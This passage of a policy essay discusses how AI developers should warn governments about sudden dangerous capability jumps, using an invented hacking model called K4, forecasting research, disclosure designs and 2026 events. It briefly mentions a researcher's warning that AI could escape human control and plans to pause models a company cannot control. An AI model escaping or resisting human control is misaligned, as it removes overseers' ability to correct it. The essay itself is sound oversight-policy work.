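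Numbers worked less well for the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave too many answers close to 0% or 100%. Some of this gap came from how the researchers converted phrases into numbers, and it shrank to 6% when they used the meanings people usually give the phrases. Among the more accurate half of participants, there was no significant difference.

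Training may correct much of this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The Canadian intelligence analysts, however, were underconfident, so a developer should find out whether its own staff are overconfident or underconfident before it adjusts their figures.

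Stating probabilities in words also loses information that good forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them to the broad categories used in official word scales made them less accurate. The loss can matter in practice. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs gave the plan a "fair" chance of success. Friedman and colleagues note that others misread the word, and that David Gray, one of the generals involved, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

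On balance, a developer should give a number, say that it is a judgement, and round it to the nearest five or ten percentage points. Rounding to 60% avoids the false precision that critics would rightly object to in a figure like 61.3%.

### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, and confidence is how good a basis the developer has for that probability. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled pack is 50%, and further study won't change it. Someone who knows nothing about an election between two candidates may also give each a 50% chance, but an hour's reading could change that estimate a lot.

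Mixing confidence with probability can mislead a government. In 2002, American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that "high confidence" could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

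The distinction affected a decision in 2007, when CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But the CIA could not find the programme's other parts, so he gave the judgement only "low confidence". Bush, whose policy required an imminent threat, decided not to attack.

A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell why confidence is low. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much further study could change the estimate. They tested these ideas on 223 national security officials, using invented scenarios that varied each element separately. All three affected the officials' answers, and the prospect of learning more had its strongest effect on whether they wanted to delay.

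A developer can cover all three in a few words. In the K4 warning, the developer says that the evidence is thin, two testers disagree, and a test on the government's own network could change the estimate. An official can see from this that a quick test is worth waiting for. If the developer had written that further tests were unlikely to help, the official would have had less reason to wait.

### Users, rivals and the decision

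A warning should say how much skill and access someone needs to use the new ability. A warning about "sophisticated actors" suggests foreign intelligence services, but an ordinary criminal could also use a model that attacks networks unaided. The developer should say whether it has watched beginners use the model or is only inferring what they could do. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed how poorly a model's test scores can reflect the help it gives beginners.

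The developer should give its best estimate of when others may reach the same ability, and the reason for it, because that date determines how long defenders have to prepare. A jump from a very large training run may take rivals many months to match, while one from a cheap new tool could spread in weeks. The industry letter of August 2026 gives no such date. Insurance Journal quotes its appeal to use "the defenders' window", but a hospital planning repairs needs to know whether that window will last three months or two years.

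A developer should request something the recipient has the power to do. CAISI can test a model, for example, but it cannot make the whole industry "act decisively". The deadline also needs a reason, or officials may treat it as a sales tactic. In the K4 warning, a decision by 18 December leaves 17 days for the test before staff start using the model. The NSA's encryption advisory met both conditions. The agency told the operators of particular government systems to speed up a particular change, and Otto notes that the advisory came shortly before an existing deadline of 1 January.

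The developer should also say what evidence would make it withdraw the warning. ODNI asks analysts to name such evidence where appropriate. This shows that the claim can be wrong and makes it harder for the company to explain away a contrary result later. The condition has to be demanding enough. If K4 could beat the government's network half the time, it would fail ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). But if it could succeed one time in five, it would do so about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that K4 usually succeeds, but much weaker evidence that it never does. A developer worried about attackers who would keep trying should ask for more runs.

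### Interests and disagreement

A warning should include a short statement of the developer's interests, because the developer has motives both to exaggerate and to keep quiet. ODNI tells analysts to describe a source's motivation and possible bias. Disclosing these motives does not remove the bias, but an official who would have found out about them anyway may trust the company more for disclosing them first. The statement should cover both motives, because a company that admits only to fearing restrictions will seem braver than it is for sending the warning.

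Dissent is useful mainly for the reasons behind it, which a single agreed figure would hide. During the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When President Obama asked why, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

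Reporting disagreement can also cause needless delay. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, officials used a seven-point scale to rate their willingness to wait for more information.

| | Analysts largely agree | Analysts disagree substantially |
|---|---|---|
| More study could change the estimate | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| More study is unlikely to change it | 4.3 | 5.0 |

When more study was unlikely to help, officials were still noticeably keener to wait if analysts disagreed. Disagreement made almost no difference when more study could help. A developer should therefore say whether the disagreement affects the decision. For K4 it does not, because a test is worth running whether the chance is 25% or 60%. If the company were asking power stations to disconnect from outside networks, the gap between those estimates could change the decision.

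### An earlier list of reporting fields

In June 2024, six researchers proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI abilities to the US government. An appendix to O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, lists what a report should contain:

- the developer's or evaluator's name and address
- a standard identifier for the model
- a mark showing how sensitive the information is
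- a full account of the tests for dangerous abilities, their results and who took part
- current and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident
- the computing used in training, including the chips and their location

Only one of the K4 warning's ten parts, the account of testing, clearly appears on this list. The proposed report is a good record of what the model is, who made it and how the company protects it, but it has no field for what the developer expected, how likely the danger is, when rivals may catch up or what the government should decide. O'Brien and colleagues discuss possible responses at length but leave the receiving office and other agencies to connect each report with a response. That could take days, even though the developer already knows some of what they need, such as its own release date.

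The two lists work well together. The ten parts can form a one-page message, and the 2024 fields can form a standard annex that lets officials file and compare reports. The K4 message lacks a sensitivity mark and any information about safeguards, both of which an official would want. Neither list has been proved in use. O'Brien and colleagues say theirs needs testing in practice, and the evidence for the ten parts comes from separate experiments and from intelligence work, not from trials of complete warnings.

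### When the details are dangerous

An official usually needs to know what a model did, how often and under what conditions. A developer can often provide this information without revealing how to do it again, which is what an attacker needs to know. For K4, the message should include the number of successful runs but not the commands the model used.

O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and its training and fine-tuning techniques, because these are commercially sensitive and thieves could use them to build a competing system. But the training method may be the best clue to how soon others will catch up. The developer can reduce this problem by estimating the effort needed to repeat the work, for example by writing that a skilled team could do it in six weeks for $2 million using published methods.

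How much proof a warning should include depends on the type of finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that a complete attack like the one on a weaker version of HAWK is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A partial speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify, because even a machine-checked proof needs expert review. A warning about a partial weakness may therefore need a separate, restricted document for a few named specialists.

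| Detail | Confidential warning | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did, and how often | Yes | In general terms |
| Systems at risk | Yes | Once their owners can protect them |
| Systems not at risk | Yes | Yes, if it gives attackers no useful clue |
| Date of discovery | Yes | Only if it gives rivals no useful clue |
| Working attack or full proof | Separately, to named experts | Only if no system in use is affected |
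| Training method | No; give the effort needed to copy it | No |

By these rules, Anthropic was right to publish its HAWK and AES attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI were right to withhold the methods behind the later, more serious weaknesses.

A warning can withhold the method and still be specific about everything else. Tsai (2026) records in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that the NSA's urgent advisory of 2 December described "a significant threat". Its joint statement the same day denied an "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was because of the apparently mixed messages. By 5 December, a US official was telling the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

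The statements could all have been true, because an attack may be almost impossible this month but plausible within a few years, and replacing encryption takes years, so organisations should start at once. The agencies could have explained this by giving rough probabilities of an attack within the next month and within the next three years, without naming a cipher. Rivals could still have inferred from those figures that there was something to find, but the agencies had already disclosed that when they announced the discoveries.

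## Who should receive a warning, and what should happen next?

The MAUD Committee (1941), a secret group of British physicists, reported that an atomic bomb was possible. Its members wrote that they had started out more sceptical than convinced. They estimated that 25 pounds of active material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to make it would cost about £5 million, and that a bomb could be ready in as little as two years. The warning was specific, and American leaders respected the scientists who wrote it.

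Britain sent the committee's minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, who headed the US government's Uranium Committee, and got almost no response. In August the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar, and went to see Briggs. The Nuclear Museum's short biography *Mark Oliphant* quotes him as dismayed that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant spoke to other leading physicists instead, and they took the message to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush briefed President Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but not to start production without permission.

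Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how an American liaison office in London sent Bush a draft of the report in July, before Oliphant arrived, so it is hard to say how much Briggs delayed the response by keeping the report in his safe. But both routes that worked bypassed Briggs. If Britain had relied on him alone, an accurate warning from a trusted ally could have gone no further.

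An AI developer can reduce this risk by sending the same warning to two offices. If each office fails to pass on one warning in ten, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one in a hundred. But in the earlier example of six steps that each work 90% of the time, making one step 99% reliable raises the share of jumps that lead to action only from 53% to 58%. A government also has to decide in advance who will test the claim, who will act on it and by when.

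### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator, and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues adapted this practice to dangerous AI abilities. A "finder", such as a company employee, a government tester or an independent researcher, reports the ability to a clearinghouse, which alerts the "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond.

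In their cyber example, a developer learns before release that its model is good at attacking computers, and reports this. The government and AI companies then use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure before the public learns the model has it. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in 2026, but it chose the defenders itself. A government clearinghouse could choose them based on how much harm an attack on each would do.

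A shorter version of the proposal, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), suggests an office of 15 people with a first-year budget of $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year. At the top of that range, the office would receive about four reports every working day. Each type of danger would have its own working group, led by the agency that knows it best, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, responsibility would pass to the President and the National Security Council.

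Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred to put the clearinghouse in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. That made sense in 2024, because BIS already received reports from developers under an executive order from President Biden that has since been revoked. But after the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, a developer might hesitate to report to the bureau that could restrict its product. Kraprayoon and colleagues also considered CAISI's predecessor, and noted that companies may worry less about reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

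The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed widely agreed that existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for silence might report everything, while others might report nothing because they are unsure the law would protect them. A clearinghouse with 15 staff could handle some unnecessary reports, but it could not detect when a company had failed to report.

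### Reports tied to automatic safeguards

In July 2026, Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposed adding a second layer to this system, modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The first layer is a clearinghouse much like O'Brien and colleagues', in which BIS receives reports and CAISI judges them. It covers models that companies use internally, including those they never plan to release. Each group of defenders would have a prewritten "playbook" of responses, such as cutting a model off from a network.

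The second layer sets the safeguards for each model by means of three scores, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans. The first score estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

damage score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing used in training. *A* measures how freely the model can act, and *R* measures how many systems and users it can reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If staff connect a model to more of the company's systems and *R* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the score rises tenfold even though the model is no more capable.

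The second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta provisionally gives an hour with full access to the model's internals five times the weight of an hour with ordinary outside access, so 500 hours by a fully independent team with ordinary access would count as 100. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

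The damage score could badly underrate a new capability jump. A model in a sealed test environment can reach almost nothing, so *R* is close to zero and the score is low, even if the model has just learned to break into well-defended networks. To prevent this, Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for highly capable models. A dangerous test result could also trigger tighter safeguards at once, without waiting for the scores to change, and for capability jumps this trigger matters more than the formula.

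The system's best feature is that it compares companies. If two developers separately report that their models have crossed the same danger level within a few weeks, the clearinghouse can see that the ability is spreading, which neither company could know alone. Mehta admits that neither BIS nor CAISI has the legal mandate for this work and that the scores could give false assurance.

### A weekly council and a larger CAISI

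A month later, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a simpler arrangement in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to discuss incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the evidence was and what to do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the President.

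The council would need no new law or agency, so a president could start it within weeks. It would also combine what companies know about their own models with what intelligence agencies know about foreign ones. But a company may not want to describe a surprising result in front of its rivals. Asking for the most dangerous story every week could also tire the official who reads the answers, unless each assessment gives a probability. And if everything depends on one official, that person could fail to pass on a warning, as Briggs did.

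In a 2026 plan, the think tank IFP instead proposes building up CAISI. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year, and had earlier proposed a staff of 184. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies, hire outside evaluators and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The budget is about ten times that of the proposed clearinghouse because CAISI would test models as well as sort reports. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, also recommends that CAISI lead work on AI risks across the government. It advises officials to draft a plan now for compulsory testing and reporting, in case voluntary cooperation fails.

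A stronger CAISI could learn of a jump before the company has written a warning, but it could only advise. Its staff would also depend on the companies for access and might become reluctant to upset them.

| Design | First receiver | Who can act | Speed | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | A small clearinghouse | Defender agencies and companies | Same day, if the office has staff on duty | Too many trivial reports, or silence about serious ones |
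| Two-layer system | A clearinghouse, with CAISI | Defender groups; some safeguards tighten automatically | Immediate for dangers on the list | Scores that underrate an unreleased model |
| Weekly council | Officials and rival companies together | One White House official | Up to a week | Companies hold back, or the official does nothing |
| Larger CAISI | Government testers, some inside companies | CAISI can test and advise, but not give orders | Possibly before the company sends a warning | Dependence on the companies' goodwill |

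No government has tried any of these designs in full for AI, so this comparison relies on reasoning and on experience in other fields. The designs could be combined, with a clearinghouse receiving warnings, CAISI testing the claims, and the council handling decisions too big for one agency. The developer should send its warning to the clearinghouse and CAISI at the same time. If neither acknowledges it within a day, the developer should contact the White House official directly.

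### What the 24-hour rule achieved in 2020

Governments already have a duty to warn of public health threats before anyone is sure of the danger. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event might become an international emergency. Officials must report an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

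The system did not work as intended when COVID-19 appeared. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website and from a report on a disease-tracking service. It asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January, although the rules call for a first reply within 24 hours. It declared an international emergency on 30 January. In 2021 an independent panel, which the WHO had set up at its members' request, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many countries waited instead of preparing.

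The treaty's 24 hours begin only when a government has finished assessing the event, so a reluctant government has a reason to assess slowly. A reporting country risks losing trade and tourism, much as a developer risks having its product restricted. For AI, the 24 hours should therefore begin with the first test result that meets the standard for reporting, even if the developer still suspects the test was faulty.

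The WHO could act on information from sources other than the government concerned and ask that government to confirm it. An AI clearinghouse should have the same power. If it heard a rumour about a new model, it could ask the company about it and expect a first answer within a day.

The four questions would also work for AI with small changes. A developer could ask whether a new ability could cause serious harm, whether it was unexpected, whether others may soon have it, and whether somebody outside the company needs to act. If the answer to at least two were yes, the developer would have to report the ability. This rule would cover dangerous abilities that developers expected as well as capability jumps. For K4, the invented model that can break into well-protected companies, all four answers would be yes on the day it was tested.

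### Responses agreed in advance

February 2020 shows that a loud warning may lead to no action if nobody has agreed how to respond. IFP recommends that CAISI write "if-then" commitments, in which a certain level of ability or risk triggers a particular response. Egan and colleagues want contingency plans for the same reason. The ladder below is one way to apply these ideas to a jump in hacking ability. Its deadlines are illustrative.

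| Step | When it applies | Who decides | Deadline | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A report meets the two-yes test | Director of CAISI | Results within 14 days | When the company and the clearinghouse have the results |
| Defender access | The test confirms the ability, or the danger is too near to wait | Director of CISA | First defenders start within another 14 days | When they have made the agreed repairs |
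| Restricted release | Defenders cannot finish before the planned release | Secretary of Commerce | Decision within 7 days of CISA's request | After 30 days, unless renewed with written reasons |
| Pause in training or internal use | The company cannot secure or control the model | The President | Decision within 48 hours of a request | After 14 days, unless renewed with written reasons |

Suppose the developer of K4 sends its warning on 7 December, CAISI reports by 21 December, and the first defenders start work by 4 January. If a rival matches K4 on 1 April, those defenders will have had about 12 weeks to find and repair flaws. Any delay by officials before the defenders start would shorten that time by the same amount.

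Each step imposes a greater burden than the one before, so it needs stronger evidence. Officials should be able to skip steps in an emergency, such as the theft of a model, but in ordinary cases following the order protects the company that reports. A company has less reason to stay quiet if it expects officials to test its claim and help defenders first, rather than begin with restrictions as they did in June 2026.

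The expiry dates serve the same purpose, because they tell a company when officials must justify a restriction again. Mehta warns that companies may hide their progress if strict rules take effect suddenly at a known level of ability, and recommends gradual, predictable steps. Even gradual steps give a company some reason to hide a result that would trigger the strictest rules, so this approach works best when government testers can find the result themselves.

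No American law clearly gives an official general power to order the last step. Congress would have to create that power, or companies would have to agree in advance, by contract, to follow such orders. The first two steps need only cooperation, and the government could start them now.

Egan et al. and Mehta also recommend regular exercises. Mehta would measure how long it takes to sort a report and how many of the planned protections people put in place. A government could cheaply find officials who fail to pass on warnings, as Briggs did, by sending mock warnings to its own offices and timing the replies.

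### Secret or public?

A secret warning gives defenders a head start over attackers, which is the main reason O'Brien and colleagues want reports to reach the government before the public. Secrecy works well when a few organisations can fix the problem, as when a browser maker repairs its own product and sends the update to everyone. But when thousands of hospitals and water companies have to act, nobody can tell them all and still keep the secret. Secrecy also makes a warning easier to ignore, because outsiders cannot ask what happened to a warning they do not know about.

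IFP generally favours public disclosure of how far AI has automated AI research, with exceptions for sensitive breakthroughs. It argues that outside experts can then check the companies' claims and improve the government's response. This argument is strong for disclosing general measures of progress but much weaker for disclosing details that would help someone attack a particular system.

For most jumps, a developer could warn the government privately first and agree a date for a public version. Software researchers often allow 90 days. The date should move only if a named official gives a reason, because an office that can postpone publication indefinitely could keep the warning locked away, as Briggs did. For a weakness in encryption, which may take years to replace, the developer could tell the public what to change long before explaining why. The NSA did this in December 2026.

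A developer that warns a government in secret can also prove later what it said. It can run the warning through a standard program that turns any document into a short code, and publish the code with a date. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later sees the warning can confirm that nobody has altered it. If the developer also published a code for every routine report, a new code would not show that something alarming had happened.

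### One government or several?

The MAUD report illustrates both the value and the danger of warning another country. Britain lacked the money and factories to build a bomb quickly by itself, so it gained from warning an ally that had them. But too few people in Washington saw the report. Soviet spies in Britain also passed on its findings, and in March 1942 Stalin received a report that included them.

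An AI company should warn its own government first, because that government has the most power over it. Warning a second government provides a check on the first. If officials in Washington ignored a warning about a model, UK AISI could run its own test and raise the matter with them. Countries also differ in whom they trust, as they did before the invasion of Ukraine, and a government may believe its own testers more readily than a foreign company or spy agency.

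Mehta proposes a clearinghouse in each country, all using the same reporting form. CAISI and UK AISI could receive the full evidence about an American or British model, while other governments receive what they need to protect their own networks. The United States might forbid a company from sharing some findings abroad, so the American and British governments should agree on the rules before an urgent case arises.

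Warning a rival is harder to justify, but it can make sense. If a model could help terrorists make a contagious disease, China would need to prepare as much as anyone else. Egan and colleagues recommend discussing how to respond to AI incidents even with adversaries. Governments could use those discussions to share advice on protection without explaining how the model works.

### A second route for staff

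These designs mostly rely on a company's leaders to send the warning, but staff may disagree with those leaders. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

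In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. The sources are a small and probably unrepresentative share of the companies' staff. But they described breakthroughs that had shocked researchers, and a capability warning should report surprises of that kind. The article gives no test scores, so an official who read it could do little except ask the companies what had happened.

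Some staff have spoken under their own names. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views of AI to back the same bill. He was due to testify to New York's city council in October alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A public resignation can move politicians, but a person can do it only once, and it suits a general warning better than confidential evidence about one model.

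The risks for employees who stay at a company and speak to outsiders became a public dispute that autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) set out both sides. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. OpenAI said the three had breached its policies by mishandling sensitive information, and described a pattern of misconduct.

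The three researchers describe their dismissals differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Balesni believed the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its interests. Chan also quoted OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

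OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But in a joint letter, the three said the dismissals had made current employees afraid to speak up. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons, because colleagues who do not know what they may disclose will avoid raising even permitted concerns. A much harsher example comes from China, where police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, in January 2020 after he warned colleagues about COVID-19.

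A protected government channel would serve both sides better than making employees choose between silence and the press. Employees could report to a cleared official without giving documents to journalists or deciding which secrets an outside group may see. California law protects some reports of catastrophic danger, but an employee may not be sure that a surprising test result counts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would cover dangers to public safety and national security more broadly.

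The channel should lead to a different office from the one that receives the company's own warnings, so that no single official can ignore both. Staff can be mistaken, and some will have grudges, so the office should ask for first-hand evidence and then take the ladder's first step, an independent test. The office must also protect the person who reported. Only seven people tested K4, so managers could work out who had complained if officials asked a pointed question about the result. Officials could hide the source by regularly asking every developer the same questions about its latest tests.

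### Leaks, capture and antitrust

Each additional recipient could leak the warning. Leaving the method of attack out of the first message limits the damage from a leak, and a log of who opened each report would discourage careless sharing. These precautions cannot stop a determined spy, but the company holds the same secrets and may be easier to steal from than a secure government office.

A more serious objection is that the companies could capture the office that receives their warnings. They have much of the expertise, can hire the office's staff at higher pay, and might persuade it to treat every alarming result as routine. Mehta's remedies include a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical staff for the government to check the companies' claims itself. IFP's plan to place officials inside companies would make capture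 more likely unless CAISI rotated them regularly.

The government can also abuse the system, a danger to which Mehta gives unusual attention. Officials could use safety reports to spy on a company's plans, demand secret access to its models or punish a company that has fallen out of favour. The open conflict between the administration and Anthropic in 2026 makes this fear reasonable. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, allow companies to challenge decisions in court and make the system expire unless Congress renews it. These limits would encourage companies to be candid more than any promise of goodwill would, because they would also bind the next administration.

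Antitrust law poses a narrower problem. If rival companies share release dates or agree to delay their products, a court might treat this as collusion. A clearinghouse avoids most of this risk because each company reports to the government and not to its competitors. The weekly council carries more of it. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that Congress could protect the exchange of safety information, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015, or that the Federal Trade Commission could promise not to act against it. This protection should cover test results and defensive plans, but not prices or customers. If a pause is necessary, an official should order or request it so that competitors do not have to negotiate one.

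### Would resilience do more good?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. On this view, governments should focus less on predicting each jump and more on whether hospitals can restore their systems after an attack and software makers can fix flaws quickly.

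Resilience helps even when no warning comes, whether because developers miss or conceal a jump or because an ability first appears in a foreign model. It would also be useful if AI progress slowed, because hospitals and power companies face ordinary criminals too. The events of 2026 support the case for resilience, since Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was early and credible, but the maintainers of open-source software still could not keep up with the reports that followed.

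Resilience and warning also make each other more valuable. The number of flaws defenders can fix before an attack is roughly their weekly repair rate multiplied by the weeks of notice they have. Suppose a model can find 5,000 serious flaws, and defenders can fix 100 a week. With ten weeks' notice they fix 1,000, or 20%. Doubling either the notice or the repair rate raises the share to 40%, and doubling both raises it to 80%. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe, they need more notice.

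General preparation also works less well against some dangers than others. Good backups help against almost any attack on a hospital's computers, but they don't protect encrypted messages that a spy has already copied. An organisation that wants to replace its encryption first needs to know which methods are safe. The three researchers also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hacking and codebreaking have checkable answers, so they are among the areas where sudden jumps are most likely and specific warnings most useful.

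The two approaches compete for senior officials' attention but hardly for money. The proposed clearinghouse would cost $8 million in its first year, too little to make much difference to the security of a country's hospitals, and IFP's plan includes both a larger CAISI and spending on cyber and biological defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have the better case for officials' attention, at least for software. In 2026 warnings arrived faster than people could make repairs, so the next large investment should go to software maintainers.
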